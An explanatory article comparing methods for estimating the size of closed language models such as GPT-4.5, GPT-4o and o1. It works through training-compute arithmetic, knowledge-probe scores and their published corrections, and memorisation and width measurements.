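With GPT-4.5 the estimates start from training compute. One calculation from an online discussion in 2025 assumes that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 H100s and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then assumes that one parameter in eight is active, and that OpenAI got the most out of its compute by training on about 120 tokens per active parameter. The rest is arithmetic:

- 5 × 10²⁶ = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters)
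- active parameters ≈ 830 billion
- training tokens ≈ 120 × 830 billion ≈ 100 trillion
- total parameters ≈ 8 × 830 billion ≈ 6.7 trillion

The first weak point is the compute figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% of peak speed would be roughly 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure is near the top of that range, although OpenAI could have used more compute by training at lower precision. The number of chips is also harder to estimate from any one site, because OpenAI had to train across several clusters. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*.

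Two other Epoch AI figures are lower. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses around $200 million as an illustrative cost for the main stage of training. From benchmark scores, Epoch AI gets only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the compute figure changes the size as follows:

| Basis for the compute | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
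|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 300 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| $200 million at $2 per H100-hour | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 440 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| 100,000 H100s | 5 × 10²⁶ | 830 billion | 6.7 trillion |

The benchmark row is probably too low, since GPT-4.5 improved most in general knowledge and writing, which many benchmarks barely test.

In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, estimates that the model has 5–7 trillion total parameters and about 600 billion active, with "big error bars". Lambert assumes ten times GPT-4's training compute, split into five times the parameters and twice the data. The estimate therefore depends on the size assumed for GPT-4. Lambert describes GPT-4 as having over 1 trillion parameters, and five times 1–1.4 trillion gives the 5–7 trillion total. Using the leaked figures of 1.8 trillion total and 280 billion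 active parameters instead gives 9 trillion total and 1.4 trillion active.

Two other figures came without a calculation. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025, Fortune) reported that outside experts thought GPT-4.5 could have as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters, but didn't name them or give their reasoning. Romero, in The Algorithmic Bridge, relayed a hypothesis of 1 trillion active and 10–15 trillion total parameters, and called it "pure speculation".

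Much of the disagreement arises because only OpenAI knows how it divided the compute between parameters and data, and what fraction of the parameters are active. At ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, 1 trillion active parameters would go with 35 trillion training tokens, and 600 billion with 58 trillion. A model with 1 trillion active parameters has 8 trillion in total if one-eighth are active, and 15 trillion if one-fifteenth are. Training compute can't determine the total, because the formula doesn't include it. The online calculation used one-eighth partly for convenience, because a 6.7-trillion-parameter model would then fit in the memory of NVIDIA's newest 72-chip system.

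GPT-4.5's price of $150 per million output tokens fits a model of almost any size in the trillions of parameters, depending on how many customers OpenAI expected. Kahn notes that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and multiplying Erdil's 200 billion by those factors gives 3–6 trillion total parameters. But few customers wanted to pay that much, and a large model with few users is expensive per token because the chips have to hold all of it, however little they do. At one byte per parameter, 6.7 trillion parameters need at least 48 H200s, which cost $144 an hour at $3 each. If they serve only ten users at 20 tokens per second each, a million tokens cost $200, more than OpenAI charged. With a few hundred users, the cost would be a small fraction of that.

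## Estimates from what a model has memorised

Another way to estimate a model's size is to ask it obscure questions to test how much it has memorised. A company can speed up a model by buying faster chips, or cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, but neither changes what the model has memorised. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, developed such a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and applied it to more than 90 closed models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1.

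A model that knows when a particular small town was founded must have stored the year in its parameters, because it can't work the year out as it could the answer to a new arithmetic problem. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes up about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one year out of about 500. Experiments that Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so one such year needs about two to five parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, even experts that are idle for a given token can hold facts, so the amount a model knows should reflect its total parameters.

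Storage capacity alone gives only a very weak lower limit on a model's size, because the answers to all 1,400 of Li's questions would fit into several thousand parameters. The questions are useful only as a sample, since a model that knows more of them probably knows more of the millions of other equally obscure facts. To estimate a model's size from its score, Li had to compare it with the scores of models whose sizes are known.

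### The first version

Li published the first version in April 2026. Wikidata, a public database of facts, was the source of 557 questions, and 345 questions asked for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. GPT-5 wrote most of the easier questions.

Li sorted the questions by obscurity by putting them to six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and questions that all six failed went into a seventh tier. For example, the question about the capital of Norway is in the first tier, the question about when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded is in the fifth, and the question about which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill is in the seventh.

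A model got one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and minus one for a wrong answer. Its overall score was the average over the seven tiers. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.132

Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li ran the formula backwards. GPT-4o scored 55.3%:

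- (0.553 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 ≈ 2.86
- 10^2.86 ≈ 720 billion total parameters

o1 scored 65.4%, which gives 3.5 trillion. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, about two-thirds of the predictions were within a factor of 2 and 88% were within a factor of 3. Total parameters also predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, explaining 79% of the variation against 51%.

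### The check by Sturgeon and Chan

The paper attracted attention mainly because it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The researchers Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring. A model that guesses a lot can get a negative score on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. In Li's later results, for example, Google's Gemma 3 4B got 6% of the fifth tier right and 90% wrong. With the original penalty, that would be a score of −84%, which the code would have raised to zero. Raising the small models' scores flattens the line, so the same lead in score implies a much larger lead in size. After Sturgeon and Chan removed the floor and the bad questions, each tenfold increase in size added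 about 28 points instead of 14.7. A ten-point lead then implied a model 2.3 times as large, instead of 4.8 times.

The second problem was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. Most of these were in the harder tiers, which matter most for telling large models apart.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The corrections also changed the estimates for models of known size:

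| Model | True total | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |

The corrected line does better on most of these, especially Kimi K2.5, although Kimi and the two Qwen models are awkward tests because Li used them to sort the questions. But across all 89 models it fits worse than the original. Its 90% prediction interval is a factor of 5.7 in either direction, compared with 3 for the original. Sturgeon and Chan took the size of the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices about scoring, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as a reliable figure for GPT-5.5.

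They also thought the comparison between total and active parameters was less decisive than it looked. The active counts of the open models fall in a narrow range, which limits how much variation they can explain. The typical error in predicted size was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters, only slightly worse than the 1.49 for total parameters.

Li accepted the criticism. In a public reply, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li also recalculated the estimate for GPT-5.5 with ten combinations of scoring rule and comparison models, and got results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

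### The revised figures

Li then revised the paper. Wrong answers now score zero, the same as declining to answer, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer has any effect. Li also fixed or replaced flawed questions and increased the number of open-weight models to 93. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters.

The new line is:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.242

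Its 90% prediction interval is a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The revised paper still contains the old table of sizes, including 720 billion for GPT-4o, so readers can easily pick up an outdated number. The new scores are in an appendix, which gives no sizes for closed models. Putting those scores into the new formula gives:

| Model | Score | Total parameters | 90% prediction interval |
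|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | 92 billion | 29–290 billion |
| o1 | 73.6% | 1.3 trillion | 400 billion–4.1 trillion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not listed | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | not listed | – | – |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 68.6% | 620 billion | 190 billion–2.0 trillion |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Li excluded some open-weight models from the fit because they refused to answer unusually often or because later training had damaged their recall. A closed model may have the same problem, and outsiders can't check because they don't know its true size. Very few open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, so the upper end of o1's range is also largely extrapolation.

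### GPT-4o compared with GPT-4

GPT-4 scored only 3.2 points higher than GPT-4o. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, the ratio between them is:

- 3.2 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 0.20
- 10^0.20 ≈ 1.6

So GPT-4 would be about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, whereas Erdil estimated that it was eight times as large. If Erdil were right, GPT-4o should have scored about 54%, which is 14 points below GPT-4 and roughly what GPT-4o mini scored.

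The two results are just barely compatible. If the errors in the two models' estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 8, and Erdil's ratio is right at the edge of it. The method also puts GPT-4 at about a third of its leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters. Applying the method's ratio to the leaked size instead would give GPT-4o 1.1 trillion total parameters, nearly three times the direct estimate.

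Open-weight models with similar scores also show how uncertain the estimate for GPT-4o is. Four of them scored within a point of GPT-4o in Li's results, and they have 197, 309, 397 and 671 billion total parameters.

This method underestimates the size of a model that declines questions it could have answered correctly. In the fifth tier, GPT-4o answered 56% correctly and 2% wrongly, and apparently declined most of the rest. GPT-4 guessed more readily, getting 67% right and 9% wrong. If GPT-4o had guessed as often, it would presumably have got a few more right, and its estimated size would have been closer to GPT-4's. Correcting for refusals would therefore move the ratio further from Erdil's.

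Refusals can greatly lower an estimate. Hermes 4 405B, an open-weight model that declined most of the hard questions, has an estimated size of 58 billion parameters, a seventh of its true size. The scoring rule also affects the estimates. With no penalty for wrong answers, Li estimates OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, at 2.2 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which guesses less often, at 538 billion. With a penalty of two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 is larger than the one for GPT-4.1.

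A model remembers a fact better if the fact appears often in its training text. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4o on more text than it used for GPT-4, or on text with more of the relevant facts. That would make GPT-4o look larger than it is, which could reconcile the two estimates. Li looked for a general trend of this kind and found almost none. At a given size, open-weight models scored about 0.13 points higher for each month later they were released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 0.33 points per month, the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would account for less than 5 of the 11 points needed to bring the ratio up to eight.

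But individual models can be much further from the line. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion. Also, 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists, so the estimate would be too high for a model trained heavily on computer science papers.

Erdil guessed that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The smaller model might learn facts more efficiently from the larger one than from ordinary text, or it might learn mainly reasoning and style and miss the obscure facts.

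The open-weight models suggest that distillation has little effect on these estimates. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of its much larger R1, and this version scored 57.2%, against 56.8% for the original. That was only a short round of training on a finished model, whereas Google used distillation throughout the main training of its Gemma 3 models. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions are all estimated at 80–90% of their true size, so distillation doesn't seem to have made them look larger than they are. However, all three are much smaller than GPT-4o is likely to be.

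### The other four models

The test is good evidence against the popular figure of 8 billion parameters for GPT-4o mini, at least as a total. OpenAI had compared the model's size to Llama 3 8B's, but GPT-4o mini scored 55.4% and Llama 43.8%. In the fourth tier, GPT-4o mini answered 65% of the questions and Llama 36%. No open-weight model with 8 or 9 billion parameters scored above 46%. If GPT-4o mini had 8 billion, the estimate of 92 billion would be more than eleven times too high, a larger overestimate than Li lists for any open-weight model. GPT-4o mini could still be a mixture-of-experts model with about 8 billion active parameters.

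o1's estimate is 3.3 times GPT-4o's, and in the first version it was nearly five times. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI did not build o1 on GPT-4o, since the two would then have the same number of parameters. But reasoning before answering can change the score a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% when it answered directly and 70.7% when it reasoned first, so the formula gives about 100 billion parameters for one setting and 840 billion for the other. It is the same model, which simply declined far fewer questions when it reasoned. o1 also seems to have declined fewer questions than GPT-4o.

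By contrast, the revised estimates for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and for V3, the model it was built on, differ by only a factor of 1.2. The gap between the estimates for o1 and GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that o1 has a larger base model, and it remains quite possible that the two share a base.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in Li's results, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic had withdrawn them from their paid services before Li ran the tests. The estimates for later Claude models vary too much to stand in for one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters, but with its reasoning mode on it scored only 61.6%, which corresponds to 225 billion. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, the next model, is 49 billion. Li attributes most of that drop to refusals, as Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared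 with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

One weakness of Li's test is that companies may have trained their models on different amounts of obscure material. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and religious scriptures, that appear many times in nearly every model's training data. Larger models reproduce these texts more accurately.

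The test gives a model a fragment of a text and checks whether it predicts the next word. Nikolić repeats this for many texts and fragment lengths, and also measures how much better the model does on famous texts than on obscure ones. He then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce the hundreds of accuracy figures for each model to the single number that best separates the models. He assumes that this number mainly reflects size, and fits a curve in which the parameter count grows exponentially with it.

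A second test compares two models to determine only which is larger. Even if neither had an advantage, each would be ahead on some texts by chance. The test therefore randomly reverses which model is ahead on each text and checks how often this produces an overall lead as large as the real one. It reverses all of a text's results together because a model that happens to have memorised one book well will do better on it at every fragment length. The final lower bound is the higher of the two tests' results.

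On 19 dense open-weight models, the curve explained 95% of the variation, and the paired test had precision and recall of around 90%. Nikolić then tried the method on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, and every lower bound was below the true size. However, a correct bound can still be far too low to be useful. For example, a lower bound of 50 billion parameters for GPT-4o would not help to choose between estimates of 200 and 400 billion.

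Nikolić also applied the method to 21 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The bounds rose steeply between generations at some companies and stayed under a fairly strict limit at others.

### Measuring a model's width

A model's outputs can also reveal its width, which is the number of values it uses for each token. At the last step, the model turns those values into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores therefore follow patterns that depend on the width, and researchers who collect enough scores can calculate it. Two groups did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, and OpenAI then restricted the outputs that had made it possible.

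Width narrows down a model's size but doesn't determine it, because size also depends on the number of layers and experts. Ellis and colleagues try to supply the missing information with a timing method, but its errors are large.
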